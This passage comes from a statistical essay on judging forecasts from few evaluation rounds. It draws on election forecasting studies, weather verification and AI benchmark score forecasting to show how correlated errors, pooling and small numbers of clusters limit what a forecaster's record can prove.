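US presidential elections have a similar structure, with one round every four years and 51 results per round, from the 50 states and the District of Columbia. In *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) calculated how long it would take to judge election forecasters. They give the variance formula above for the share of races a forecaster calls correctly. Errors are correlated across states because, for example, the same kinds of voters may refuse to answer pollsters everywhere. Counties and precincts would provide more results, but the researchers expect those to be even more correlated.

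The analysis first considers national winners. It compares a forecaster who has a fixed chance of calling each election correctly with a pundit who flips a coin, and it assumes that elections are independent. The forecasting website FiveThirtyEight had called three of the last four elections correctly. A forecaster who is right 75% of the time has a 37.5% chance of being ahead of the pundit after one election and a 12.5% chance of being behind. The chance of being ahead passes 95% only after 24 elections, or 96 years. It takes six elections for a forecaster who is right 95% of the time and 559 for one who is right 55% of the time.

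The researchers then compared forecasters who state different probabilities. They assumed that the true chance of the event was 89% at every election, which was FiveThirtyEight's final probability of a Biden victory in 2020. A forecaster who states 89% needs seven elections to have a 95% chance of a better Brier score than someone who always states 50%. Against someone who always states 85%, the forecaster needs 647 elections, or 2,588 years. The Brier score favours 89% over 85% only if the event has happened more than 87% of the time, and the observed frequency is reliably above 87% only after hundreds of elections.

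(Grimmer and colleagues also say that absolute error gives identical waits, which appears to be a mistake. Average absolute error favours 89% over 85% whenever the event has happened in more than half the elections, and that is already 97% likely after three. But absolute error is not a proper score, and it would favour a false claim of 100% just as readily.)

One simulation measured how much the states help by treating FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model as the truth. The model generates complete maps of correlated state results, and the simulation drew 40,000 sequences of 1,000 elections from it. An "oracle" forecast used the true probability for each state and the true average number of electoral votes. The simulation compared it with the real 2020 forecasts from The Cycle, The Economist and the prediction market PredictIt, and with FiveThirtyEight's 2016 forecast. Each forecast stayed the same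 at every election, so only luck varied. The table gives the number of elections needed to distinguish the oracle's advantage from luck at the 95% level.

| Competitor | Electoral votes, absolute error | Electoral votes, squared error | States, Brier score | States, share called correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Cycle | 653 | 529 | 17 | 55 |
| The Economist | over 1,000 | 302 | 21 | 317 |
| PredictIt | 44 | 33 | 22 | 23 |
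| FiveThirtyEight 2016 | 39 | 29 | 14 | 27 |

Pooling the states shortened the wait for The Cycle from 653 elections to 17, so correlated outcomes can still be very useful. But 17 elections take 68 years, and for PredictIt the wait fell only from 44 elections to 22. Part of the gap for The Cycle also comes from the choice of score. The 653 figure uses absolute error, for which the best forecast is the median, but the oracle predicted the average number of electoral votes, which is the best forecast for squared error. With squared error, the wait is 529 elections.

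The state Brier score also gives a safe state with three electoral votes the same weight as a close state with 20. A forecaster can therefore have better state probabilities on average and still do worse at predicting who becomes president. Similarly, someone with a good record of forecasting 50 separate AI benchmarks might be poor at predicting a combined measure, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, or the date of a milestone that depends on only a few of those benchmarks.

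Grimmer and colleagues think their estimated waits are too short, because real conditions change between elections and a method that is better in one decade may be worse in the next. That is plausible, but the waits also depend on how much the forecasts differ. A competitor whose forecasts are badly wrong will stand out much sooner than one who says 85% when the correct probability is 89%.

The real record shows how easily a short lead can disappear. In 2008 and 2012, forecasts based on polls missed the two-party vote share by 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points, while the average forecast based on "fundamentals" such as economic growth missed by 2.1 and 1.3 points respectively. In 2016 and 2020 the fundamentals forecasts did better, with average errors of 0.6 and 0.1 points, and over all four elections the two approaches had nearly the same error. The poll-based forecasters also all missed in the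 same direction in each election, so two or three of them did not provide two or three independent tests of polling.

### The replies to Grimmer, Knox and Westwood

Andrew Gelman, a statistician who helps produce The Economist's forecasts, warned with Hullman and other colleagues in *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts* (2020) that ten past elections do not provide 500 independent state results. They also discussed a FiveThirtyEight calibration plot made from hundreds of thousands of predictions. The plot included a prediction for every state on every day that a forecast was available, but the events came from only a few election years.

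Replying to Grimmer and colleagues in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?*, Gelman (2024) agreed that there are too few elections and that the states add little evidence because their results are correlated. He objected to the claim that it would take decades to show that a forecaster is better than a coin flip. Forecasters predict the margin of victory as well as the winner, and the comparison with the pundit discards the margins. Ronald Reagan won about 60% of the two-party vote in 1984, and a model that predicted this share did much more than pick the winner.

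Grimmer and colleagues responded that a forecaster who is right 85% of the time would still need 48 years to beat the coin-flipping pundit, and longer to beat a pundit who could recognise an obvious landslide. Their calculation still counts only winners, which is what Gelman objected to. Gelman is right that using margins would settle the comparison with a coin flip much sooner, just as using standardised errors required fewer outcomes than counting hits and misses in the previous section.

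Margins help much less in choosing between two serious forecasters. The simulation's electoral-vote scores use more information than who won, but even with them, the shortest wait to tell two such forecasters apart is 29 elections. Gelman accepts that the data cannot rank reasonable forecasts, though he thinks they can rule out very bad ones, such as those that gave Hillary Clinton a 99% chance in 2016.

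The economist Rajiv Sethi, whose comments Gelman published, suggested another test. A virtual trader bets on a prediction market according to a model's probabilities, and the profit measures the model's accuracy. Sethi suspects that a trader who treated every race as a coin flip would lose a lot of money. That seems right, but the test he and his colleagues ran used elections from only two years, 2020 and 2022. When a trader bets on many races in one year, a single national swing can make all the bets win or all of them lose.

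Elliott Morris of FiveThirtyEight pointed out that forecasters easily beat random guessing at the state level, because a random guesser does not know that Wyoming will vote Republican and Connecticut will vote Democratic. He said a better benchmark would be a pundit who looks up how each state voted last time. This is a sensible benchmark because knowing that Wyoming is Republican takes no forecasting skill.

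### How pooling can create skill and hide errors

Meteorologists have studied the same problem in weather forecasts. In *Measuring forecast skill*, Hamill and Juras (2006) imagined a planet with two islands, where forecasters can do no better than state how often each kind of weather occurs on each island. The daily maximum temperature is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 on both islands, with mean α on one and −α on the other. The forecasters give the probability that this temperature will be above zero.

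If α is 1, the temperature is above zero on 84% of days on the warm island and 16% of days on the cold one. Forecasters who state each island's percentage every day have a Brier score of 0.13. If the tester pools the islands, the overall frequency is 50%, and a reference forecast of 50% has a Brier score of 0.25. The forecasters seem to have removed nearly half of the error, although they know nothing about any particular day. In Hamill and Juras's simulations, this false skill kept growing as the two averages moved further apart.

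The effect was also large for real forecasts. Hamill and Juras scored 25 winters of rain forecasts for the United States using the equitable threat score, which is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for random ones. With all locations in one table, the score was 0.415. When they split the locations into six groups by how often it rained heavily and averaged the groups' scores, it was about 0.28.

Pooling can also give some groups far more weight than others. In another of their simulations, forecasts for one island had no skill and forecasts for the other had a threat score of 0.53. The simple average would be about 0.27, but the pooled score was 0.50 because the event was much more common on the island with the good forecasts, and that island supplied nearly all the hits.

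The forecaster in the first section's table who stated 80% and 20% had a Brier score of 0.16, a 36% improvement on the 0.25 for the overall base rate. But the whole improvement came from distinguishing the two groups of events. The events happened 80% of the time in one group and 20% in the other, so someone who stated each group's base rate would have scored the same.

Whether that counts as skill depends on how hard it was to know. Islanders have long weather records, but a new AI benchmark has no history, and it may take insight to see that models will pass one threshold and miss another. If anyone could have seen it from last year's scores, the right reference is a forecast based on those scores. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei, 2024) does this for thunderstorms in Australia. It uses a reference forecast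 that varies with the place and the day of the year, alongside a single overall frequency.

Hamill and Juras suggest scoring groups with different base rates separately, or changing the question so that the base rate is the same everywhere. A tester could ask, for instance, whether the temperature will exceed each island's own median. Both remedies are hard to apply to short records. If the tester estimates each group's base rate from the same few results used to score the forecaster, the reference forecast fits those results too well, which makes the forecaster's skill look too low.

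Opposite errors can also cancel in a pooled reliability diagram, as they did in the PIT values in the previous section. Suppose a forecaster answers 80 questions, 40 about coding and 40 about mathematics, and always gives a probability of 80% or 20%.

| Stated probability | Coding events that happened | Mathematics events that happened | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13 of 20 (65%) | 19 of 20 (95%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |
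| 20% | 7 of 20 (35%) | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |

The pooled reliability diagram shows perfect calibration, but the forecaster is overconfident about coding, where events given 80% happen only 65% of the time, and underconfident about mathematics. Someone using these forecasts to plan for better coding systems would be wrong by 15 percentage points at both forecast levels. The pooled Brier score is 0.16. It would be 0.1375 if the forecaster had forecast the actual frequencies in each subject, so the errors hidden by pooling account for about a seventh of the score.

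Splitting the record reveals these errors but leaves only 20 forecasts in each cell. If all 80 questions came from one round, a single surprise in coding could also have produced the difference. The same pattern across several rounds would be much stronger evidence that the forecaster misjudges the two subjects.

### Why few rounds make the correlation hard to estimate

To use the variance formula, a tester needs a value for ρ, which in practice has to be estimated from the same record. The tester compares how much the rounds differ with how much they would differ by chance if the results were independent. The number of rounds limits the precision of both this estimate and the hit rate.

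Suppose a tester has standardised errors from four rounds of 50 tasks and estimates that ρ is 0.3. If the errors are normal, the 95% confidence interval for ρ runs from about 0.11 to 0.86. The 200 results could therefore be equivalent to as many as 32 independent outcomes or fewer than five.

The estimate of ρ is also likely to be too low when the record is misleadingly good. In the model with one surprise in ten rounds, four rounds without a surprise will have similar hit rates, so the estimated ρ will be close to zero. The tester would conclude that the tasks are almost independent and attach a small standard error to a hit rate that is too high.

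Clustered standard errors do not require an estimate of ρ. The analyst divides the data into clusters, such as schools or years, and uses the variation between cluster totals to calculate uncertainty. MacKinnon and colleagues explain that the method allows any pattern of correlation within a cluster, as long as the clusters are independent of one another. But the theory assumes large samples, and they warn that tests can reject a true hypothesis far too often in small ones.

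When rounds are equal in size, the usual clustered standard error of the overall average is the standard deviation of the round averages divided by √T, where T is the number of rounds. With four rounds, that standard deviation is estimated from only four numbers, so it is very uncertain. If the analyst still uses the large-sample interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side, it contains the true value about 86% of the time instead of 95%, even if the round averages are normally distributed, and the corresponding 5% test has a false-alarm rate of about 14%.

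Bootstrapping has similar limits. In the simplest version, the analyst draws whole rounds at random, with replacement, and recalculates the hit rate, repeating this thousands of times. Four rounds allow only 35 different combinations, and the recalculated hit rates vary about 13% less than they should. If none of the four rounds contained a surprise, no bootstrap sample will contain one either.

MacKinnon and colleagues recommend a version of the "wild cluster bootstrap" for most regressions with clustered data. In its common form, the analyst keeps all the clusters but reverses the signs of the deviations in a random selection of clusters. Four rounds allow 16 patterns of signs, and each pattern has a mirror image that gives an equally extreme result. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2/16, or 0.125, when the analyst counts the observed pattern. At least six rounds are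 needed for any result to be significant at the 5% level.

Tests can also be unreliable when clusters differ greatly in size. In one experiment, *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023) used 205,566 observations in 50 clusters, one of them much larger than most, to test the effect of a treatment that always applied to the largest cluster and to a random selection of the others. Some versions of the wild cluster bootstrap rejected a true hypothesis far too often, and another version's rejection rate was often far too high or far too low. Methods that leave out one cluster at a time were much more reliable. AI forecasting records have few rounds, and these are often unequal in size, for example when a survey adds 30 new benchmarks in its third year.

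Weather forecasters have more data. Loveday and colleagues bootstrapped blocks of neighbouring places and days over a summer of about 90 days, setting the block length in each dimension to the square root of that dimension's length. Each block therefore covered about nine days, which divides the summer into roughly ten blocks. The same rule would divide four annual rounds into two blocks.

### One average per round

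The cautious solution is to average the hit rates or standardised errors within each round and treat the record as T observations, one per round. The tester then applies an ordinary t-test with T − 1 degrees of freedom. Correlation within a round no longer matters, because the test requires no assumption about how the tasks vary together.

Ibragimov and Müller, in *t−statistic based correlation and heterogeneity robust inference*, justify a general version of this method with a 2005 result by Bakirov and Székely. If the observations are independent and normal with the same mean, a t-test at the 5% level or below remains conservative even when their variances differ. A round of 50 tasks and a round of ten can therefore each contribute one average, even though the smaller round's average is noisier.

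Suppose the hit rates in four rounds of 50 tasks are 96%, 94%, 98% and 72%, for an average of 90%. Treating the 200 results as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of 86% to 94%. Treating each round as one observation gives a much wider interval. The four hit rates have a standard deviation of 12.1 points, so their mean has a standard error of 6.1 points. With three degrees of freedom, the multiplier is 3.18 instead of 1.96, and the interval runs from 71% to beyond 100%. The record is compatible with both excellent and quite poor coverage.

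The table shows how the margin shrinks as rounds accumulate. The margins use a standard deviation of 16.8 points for the round averages, which follows from assuming 90% coverage, 50 tasks per round and ρ = 0.3.

| Rounds | Multiplier | Margin on the coverage estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | ±151 points |
| 3 | 4.30 | ±42 points |
| 4 | 3.18 | ±27 points |
| 6 | 2.57 | ±18 points |
| 10 | 2.26 | ±12 points |
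| 20 | 2.09 | ±8 points |

Two rounds are useless for this purpose. Going from two to four helps a lot, mainly because the tester learns how much the rounds vary.

The method still requires the rounds to be independent. If progress speeds up one year and stays fast the next, a forecaster who does not adjust will make the same error twice. The tester also has to decide where one round ends and another begins. Ibragimov and Müller's *Inference with few heterogeneous clusters* offers a test for such decisions. The test assumes that a finer division, such as months instead of years, gives correct standard errors, and checks whether the data contradict that assumption. With only three or four years of data, it may well miss dependence between months, so passing it would be weak grounds for counting every month as a separate round.

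The t-test also assumes that the averages are roughly normally distributed, and rare surprises violate this assumption. If the four hit rates had been 96%, 94%, 98% and 96%, the interval would be 93% to 99%. In the model where one round in ten contains a surprise, the true coverage is 90%, below that interval. Four rounds without a surprise cannot show how often surprises will occur.

Average bias is easier to detect than poor coverage. Suppose a forecaster's average standardised errors in four annual rounds are 0.6, 1.4, 0.9 and 1.7, where positive values mean that models scored higher than forecast. The mean is 1.15 and its 95% interval runs from 0.4 to 1.9. If the rounds are independent, four years are enough to show that this forecaster has been underestimating progress, although the size of the bias remains uncertain.

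## Can many tasks and benchmarks make up for few evaluation rounds?

An AI benchmark may contain thousands of questions, but extra questions mainly make its score more precise. Forecasting dozens of benchmarks at once can add evidence about the forecaster, though how much depends on the error correlation ρ. There appears to be no direct estimate of ρ for AI benchmark forecasts, so the evidence below is indirect.

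### More questions make a score more precise

The error in a forecast of a benchmark score has two parts. The first is the gap between the forecast and the score the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions. The second is the luck of which questions the benchmark contains. Adding questions shrinks only the second part.

Suppose a forecaster predicts a score of 70% and the first part of the error has a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. On a benchmark of 200 questions, luck adds an error with a standard deviation of about 3.2 points, which brings the standard deviation of the total error to 6.8. With 2,000 questions, luck adds only 1.0 point and the total falls to 6.1. The larger benchmark measures performance more precisely, but it still gives only one outcome to compare with one forecast.

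Dividing a benchmark into parts doesn't help either. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the statistical method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses average benchmark scores instead of answers to individual questions. It notes that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight in the index without adding any data. Counting the halves as two outcomes when testing forecasts would have the same effect. According to Epoch AI, the index now covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models, but four of the 59 are old and revised versions of the same two parts of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark.

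More data cannot remove differences in how people run a test. Anthropic claimed that its October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Epoch AI ran the test 16 times and got an average of 55%, give or take 3 points. A forecast of 64% would miss Anthropic's figure by 1 point and Epoch AI's average by 9.

### How closely benchmark scores move together

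Researchers often summarise benchmark scores with principal component analysis. The first principal component is the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found that this component was a weighted average of all the benchmarks and interpreted it as general capability. The component explained about 80% of the variance, according to Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), who used the same kind of component to forecast scores.

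If five benchmarks all have the same correlation with one another, an 80% share for the first component implies a correlation of 0.75, not 0.8. For K benchmarks with correlation r, the first component explains (1 + (K − 1)r)/K of the variance, so even five unrelated benchmarks would give a share of 20%. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that principal component analysis treats all variance as shared, while a factor model allows each benchmark some error of its own.

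Later estimates of the general component range from about half the variance to 90%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) fitted a factor model to 156 language models and ten benchmarks, and one factor explained 75%. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that the first component explained 90% for 19 models and five benchmarks. The figure of about half comes from Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, in which Greg Burnham analysed benchmarks created since 2023 and filled in missing scores using similar cases. (An older analysis, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.)

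The choice of models accounts for some of this disagreement. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, with 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. It warns that including models with a wide range of release dates inflates these correlations. Almost any benchmark will rank a 2025 model above a 2019 one, but the order of models released a few months apart may vary between benchmarks.

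Krakauer dealt with this by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores against release date and analysing the deviations from the lines. The first component then explained 77% of the variance instead of 90%, and the deviations on any two benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.71. (Krakauer compares this with 0.82 for the raw scores, but that average comes from eight benchmarks. For the same five, a 90% share implies about 0.87.)

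The correlation may also change over time. Krakauer's first component explained 92% of the variance among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among seven released in the following six months. Krakauer attributes the fall to developers specialising, which is plausible, but seven models per period are too few to estimate the size of the change reliably.

### Why correlated scores need not mean correlated errors

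The correlation between errors on different benchmarks falls as the forecaster predicts more of what the scores have in common. Suppose general capability accounts for 80% of the variance in each benchmark's results and the remaining 20% is specific to that benchmark. A forecaster who cannot predict either part has errors with a correlation of 0.8. If the forecaster predicts 90% of the variance in general capability, the general part of the error variance falls from 0.80 to 0.08, while the specific part stays at 0.20. The correlation is then 0.08/0.28, or about 0.29.

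| Share of general variance predicted | Correlation between errors |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.29 |
| 99% | 0.04 |

Better forecasts can also have more correlated errors. If the forecaster in the third row learns to predict half of the variation specific to each benchmark, the specific part of the error falls to 0.10. The total error is then smaller, but a larger fraction of it is shared across benchmarks, so ρ rises to 0.44.

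The main error that benchmarks still share comes from forecasting general capability. Ho and colleagues give each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is σ(α(C − D)), where σ is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Given a model's capability, this formula explains an average of 81% of the variance in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results. But a forecaster has to estimate C for next year's models, and if that estimate is too low, the forecasts for all the benchmarks will be too low.

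This happened with reasoning models. Ho and colleagues used data up to the start of September 2024, just before the first of these models came out, to extend the trend in record-setting capabilities, and slightly underestimated the next year's results. They chose that date because it was the hardest for their method, so we can't tell from this miss how often such surprises happen.

An error in C changes mid-range scores the most because the sigmoid is steepest in the middle. Suppose a forecaster underestimates C by enough to add 0.5 to α(C − D). The actual score would be 62% on a benchmark where the forecast was 50%, 97% where it was 95%, and 8% where it was 5%. A tester who included many very easy or very hard benchmarks would see many small errors and might conclude that the forecaster had handled the surprise well.

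Other errors affect only some benchmarks. After removing the first component, Krakauer found a correlation of 0.59 between the remaining scores on MATH (competition problems) and GPQA. The correlation was 0.53 between GSM8K (school arithmetic) and HumanEval (short programming tasks), and −0.80 between GSM8K and GPQA. So a new method for training models to reason could cause shared errors on MATH and GPQA even if the forecaster predicted general capability perfectly.

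(Krakauer also treats the negative average of these correlations, −0.24, as evidence that general capability hides trade-offs between skills. But with five benchmarks, removing a component that weights them almost equally forces the remaining parts to sum to about zero. If those parts have equal variances, their average correlation must be about −0.25 whether or not there are any trade-offs.)

Which developer is ahead can also affect results on several benchmarks at once. In Ho and colleagues' data, Claude models tended to beat their predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and fall short on GeoBench, which tests the use of images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Burnham's second component also separated models this way. Models that scored high on it were good at multi-step tasks with tools and worse at vision and mathematics, and the five highest were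 all Claude models. A forecaster who expects Google to set next year's records could therefore underestimate scores on several coding benchmarks if Anthropic sets them instead.

How much benchmarks will share future surprises depends partly on why their scores move together. Burnham describes two possible reasons. A single underlying ability may raise every score as it improves, or developers may have to work on each skill separately and scores rise together because customers want models that can do everything. A breakthrough would cause forecast errors on all the benchmarks if there is a single ability, but perhaps only on a few if the skills are separate. Burnham considers the second component weak evidence for separate skills. Even if the skills are separate, a shared constraint, such as a shortage of computing power, could slow progress on all of them.

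### What values of ρ are plausible

Krakauer's 0.71 is the closest available figure to a correlation between forecast errors, because the deviations from the trend lines are the errors a forecaster would have made by using those lines. But Krakauer fitted the lines to all the models, including the latest, so any surprising results had already shifted the lines, which could make the shared errors look too small. The comparison also includes models of very different strength that came out only a few months apart, such as Llama 2 70B Chat and GPT-4. People expected those two to differ, so treating the gap as a surprise could make the correlation look too large.

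The backtests by Pimpale and colleagues allow another rough estimate of ρ. Using 38 models and six benchmarks, they repeatedly fitted curves to earlier models and predicted the scores of later ones. The root mean square error was 14.6 percentage points when they predicted from the release date alone and 6.8 points when they predicted from the model's actual first component, calculated without the benchmark they were predicting. If the 6.8 points represent the error specific to each benchmark, the shared part of the squared error is 1 − (6.8/14.6)², which gives a ρ of 0.78.

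That estimate of ρ is probably too high for forecasts of the best models, because a release date cannot distinguish a small model from a large one released on the same day. Pimpale and colleagues used the date to predict the first component of leading models, then used the result to predict their scores, with a typical error of 8.2 points. The same calculation gives a ρ of 0.31, although the 6.8-point error comes from all the models and the 8.2-point error only from leading ones. Both estimates of ρ are too low if similar benchmarks share some of the 6.8-point error.

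None of these figures is precise enough to use as the value of ρ, so the next table shows what different values would mean for a forecaster who predicts six benchmarks per round and one who predicts 59, the number in Epoch AI's index. The last two columns show how many rounds are needed to detect an average bias equal to the forecaster's stated standard deviation, using the same one-sided 5% test with 80% power. That test needs about 6.2 independent outcomes before rounding up.

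| ρ | Independent outcomes per round, 6 benchmarks | Independent outcomes per round, 59 benchmarks | Rounds needed, 6 benchmarks | Rounds needed, 59 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.0 | 8.7 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 5 | 5 |

Someone who predicted a single benchmark would need seven rounds, so six benchmarks help considerably even when ρ is 0.5. At that value of ρ, the next 53 benchmarks add the equivalent of only about a quarter of an independent outcome per round. These calculations assume that the tester knows ρ, so the single round in the first row is not a practical test.

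### A test with thousands of models and three steps

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran one of the largest tests of whether an old relationship predicts new scores. They asked what score a developer can expect from a given amount of computing power for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Developers then improve models in many different ways, so models with the same pre-training can get very different scores.

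The researchers therefore estimated the score that 98% of models at each level of computing power should not exceed. They did not use the highest score because one lucky or contaminated model can set it. For example, a model based on Llama 3.2 1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 48% on difficult mathematics problems, while the second-best model with the same base scored 8%.

For each benchmark, the boundary is a sigmoid in the logarithm of computing power. The researchers fitted it with a smoothed pinball loss, which multiplies the gap between a score and the boundary by 0.98 if the score is above and by 0.02 if it is below. This 49-to-1 weighting pushes the curve up until about 2% of models score above it.

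The data included about 5,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models that anyone can download, and 2,400 that the researchers tested themselves. The six benchmarks were IFEval for following instructions, MATH Level 5 for difficult mathematics, GPQA for science, MMLU-Pro for broad knowledge, and BBH and MuSR for reasoning. For the main test, the researchers divided the leaderboard models into four periods. The first ended in June 2024, and the others were the next three quarters, up to March 2025. They fitted the boundary to one period and tested it on the next, so the four periods gave three rounds of testing.

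On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, coverage was within two percentage points of the intended 98% in all three tests. But in the first test, too many new models exceeded the boundary on MATH Level 5 and, to a lesser extent, on IFEval. Across all six benchmarks, the average absolute error within groups of models with similar computing power was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a boundary that ignored computing power.

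An error of two percentage points is large when only 2% of models should exceed the boundary. Among 1,000 new models, about 20 would exceed a calibrated boundary, but coverage between 96% and 100% allows anything from none to 40. Someone who uses the boundary to judge how often a model will be surprisingly capable could therefore be wrong by a factor of two even if coverage is within two points of 98%.

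A useless boundary could also do well on coverage. No model could exceed a boundary set at a perfect score on every benchmark, so that boundary's coverage error would be exactly two points. The pinball loss guards against this by penalising boundaries that are too high. On new models, the sigmoid's loss was 21% lower than that of the boundary that ignored computing power, so knowing the computing power helped.

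The failure on mathematics came from a change that computing power could not capture. In a separate analysis using release dates and model size, Zhang and colleagues estimated the boundary for models with 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Over the period the data covered, it rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. A forecast that assumed a fixed link between model size and mathematics scores would have been badly wrong.

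The six benchmarks also amount to fewer than six separate tests of the link with computing power. In the same data, three principal components explained about 95% of the variance, but only the first clearly rose with computing power. Many of the thousands of models started from the same pre-training runs. The 17 most common base models account for more than 1,100 of the entries in the last period.

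The three tests included only models within the range of computing power covered in the earlier period. They show whether an old relationship still held a few months later, not whether it would hold for larger models. Forecasts of the most advanced AI systems usually have to make predictions about larger models, because developers keep increasing the computing power they use.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the boundaries with the 2,400 additional models, some released as late as March 2026. The boundaries stayed above the best scores on most benchmarks, and the main exceptions were again on MATH Level 5. This extends the test to newer models, but it is a weaker check of calibration because a boundary that is much too high would also pass.

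### Which claims pooled tasks can support

Pooling many tasks can give a precise answer about the rounds that have already happened. Suppose a record has three rounds, and the standardised errors have variance 1 and ρ = 0.3. If the tester wants the average error for tasks of this kind in only those three rounds, the shared surprises are part of what the tester is measuring. With N tasks per round, the variance of the estimate is only 0.7/(3N), which approaches zero as N grows.

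To estimate the forecaster's long-run average error, the tester must add 0.3/3, because three other rounds would have brought different surprises. Predicting the average error in the next round adds another 0.3 + 0.7/N, because that round will have its own surprise and task-specific errors. The table gives the standard errors in units of the stated standard deviation.

| What the tester wants to know | 6 tasks per round | 50 tasks per round | Unlimited tasks |
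|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in the three past rounds | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Long-run average error | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Average error in the next round | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

The results from Zhang and colleagues are good evidence about average coverage on four benchmarks during the periods they tested, but much weaker evidence that the boundary will have similar coverage in a new period. If each three-month step is an independent trial and staying within two points on all four benchmarks counts as a pass, the record is three passes out of three. That gives a 95% lower bound on the chance of passing of 0.05^(1/3), or 37%.

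Even that bound is generous, because it depends on leaving out the two benchmarks with the largest errors after seeing the results. If the tester includes them and counts only the first step as a failure, there are two passes out of three and the bound falls to 14%. Testing thousands more models in the same periods would not change either bound.

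## Can checkpoints, repeated runs or model families make up for few evaluation rounds?

Developers can test the same model many times, train it again from a different random start, or save copies of it during training. Researchers can also compare models from many developers. These methods all provide more scores before the next evaluation round, but each shows only one kind of variation.

| Source of extra scores | What varies | What stays the same |
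|---|---|---|
| Repeated evaluations | Random choices the model makes while answering | The model and the questions |
| New seeds | Random starting values and the order of the training data | The training method and the size of the model |
| Checkpoints | How far training has progressed | The training run, including its seed |
| Model families | Architecture, data and training procedure | The methods known to the field at the time |

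Repeated evaluations, new seeds (the numbers that set the random choices in training) and checkpoints all leave the training method unchanged, so they can't show how well a forecaster handles the next change in method. A checkpoint is a saved state of a model, usually from a single training run, although some datasets use the word for any released model.

Suppose the error in a forecast of next year's score has four independent parts. New methods across the field contribute a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, the developer's own choices 4, training luck 1 and randomness in the answers 2. The combined standard deviation is 7.5 points. Repeating the training and the evaluation many times would remove the last two parts but only reduce the total to 7.2. Averaging over many model families would leave only the 6 points from new methods, but the tester needs more rounds to learn how large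 that part usually is.

### Repeated evaluations and new seeds

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can get a different score each time it takes a test. To average out this noise, *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) had models make 64 attempts at each problem in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic questions.

If a model has a 70% chance of answering each of 200 questions correctly, its score on one attempt has a standard deviation of 3.2 points. Averaging 64 attempts reduces this to 0.4 points. A forecaster who predicted 60% would miss by about ten points on nearly every attempt, but all these misses would reflect the same mistake. Repeated attempts also don't show how much the score depends on the choice of questions. A model that always answers the same 140 questions correctly would score 70% every time, but could do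 much better or worse on 200 different questions.

Repeating training with new random seeds shows how much results vary by chance. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, compared ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They trained 45 of these 50 models themselves and saved about 7,000 checkpoints. Scores were mostly consistent across seeds, except that two runs at the largest size had final scores more than two standard deviations from the average. Both runs also had sudden jumps in loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A cutoff of two standard deviations can miss bad runs. If two of ten runs fell equally far below the others on a task, neither would be more than two standard deviations from the mean.

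Models with similar scores often gave different answers. Agreement between seeds settled at a Cohen's κ of about 0.5, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. On questions with four equally popular options, this would mean that two models chose the same answer about 63% of the time. The random seed may therefore matter little when forecasting a benchmark score but a lot when forecasting whether a model will solve a particular problem.

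Some abilities depend heavily on the random seed. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes models trained to add and then tested on longer numbers than those in training. At many model sizes, the runs split into one group that did well and another that did poorly. Depending on the seed, performance either seemed to jump suddenly or improved smoothly as models grew.

Suppose 20% of runs score 90% and the rest score 10%. The average is 26%, a score that no run gets. There is a 51% chance that three runs will all score 10%, and a forecaster who had seen only those three might give a narrow interval around 10%.

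Repeated training is rarest for large models because it is expensive. Delphi, a 2026 series of openly available models from the Marin Project, includes larger models than PolyPythias. Van Adrichem and colleagues used Delphi models trained with 12 amounts of computing power. Each amount had three seeds except the largest, which had one.

### Why 100 checkpoints may be worth only five

Training changes a model only slightly between neighbouring checkpoints, so a forecast that is too low for one checkpoint will probably be too low for the next. This is called serial correlation. As with benchmarks, the relevant correlation is between the forecaster's errors, not between the scores, which tend to rise during training anyway.

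Suppose someone forecasts the scores of 100 evenly spaced checkpoints, and the errors at neighbouring checkpoints have a correlation of r = 0.9. If errors k checkpoints apart have a correlation of rᵏ, the variance of the average error is larger than it would be for independent errors by a factor of about

1 + 2(r + r² + r³ + …) = (1 + r)/(1 − r) = 19.

The effective sample size is therefore

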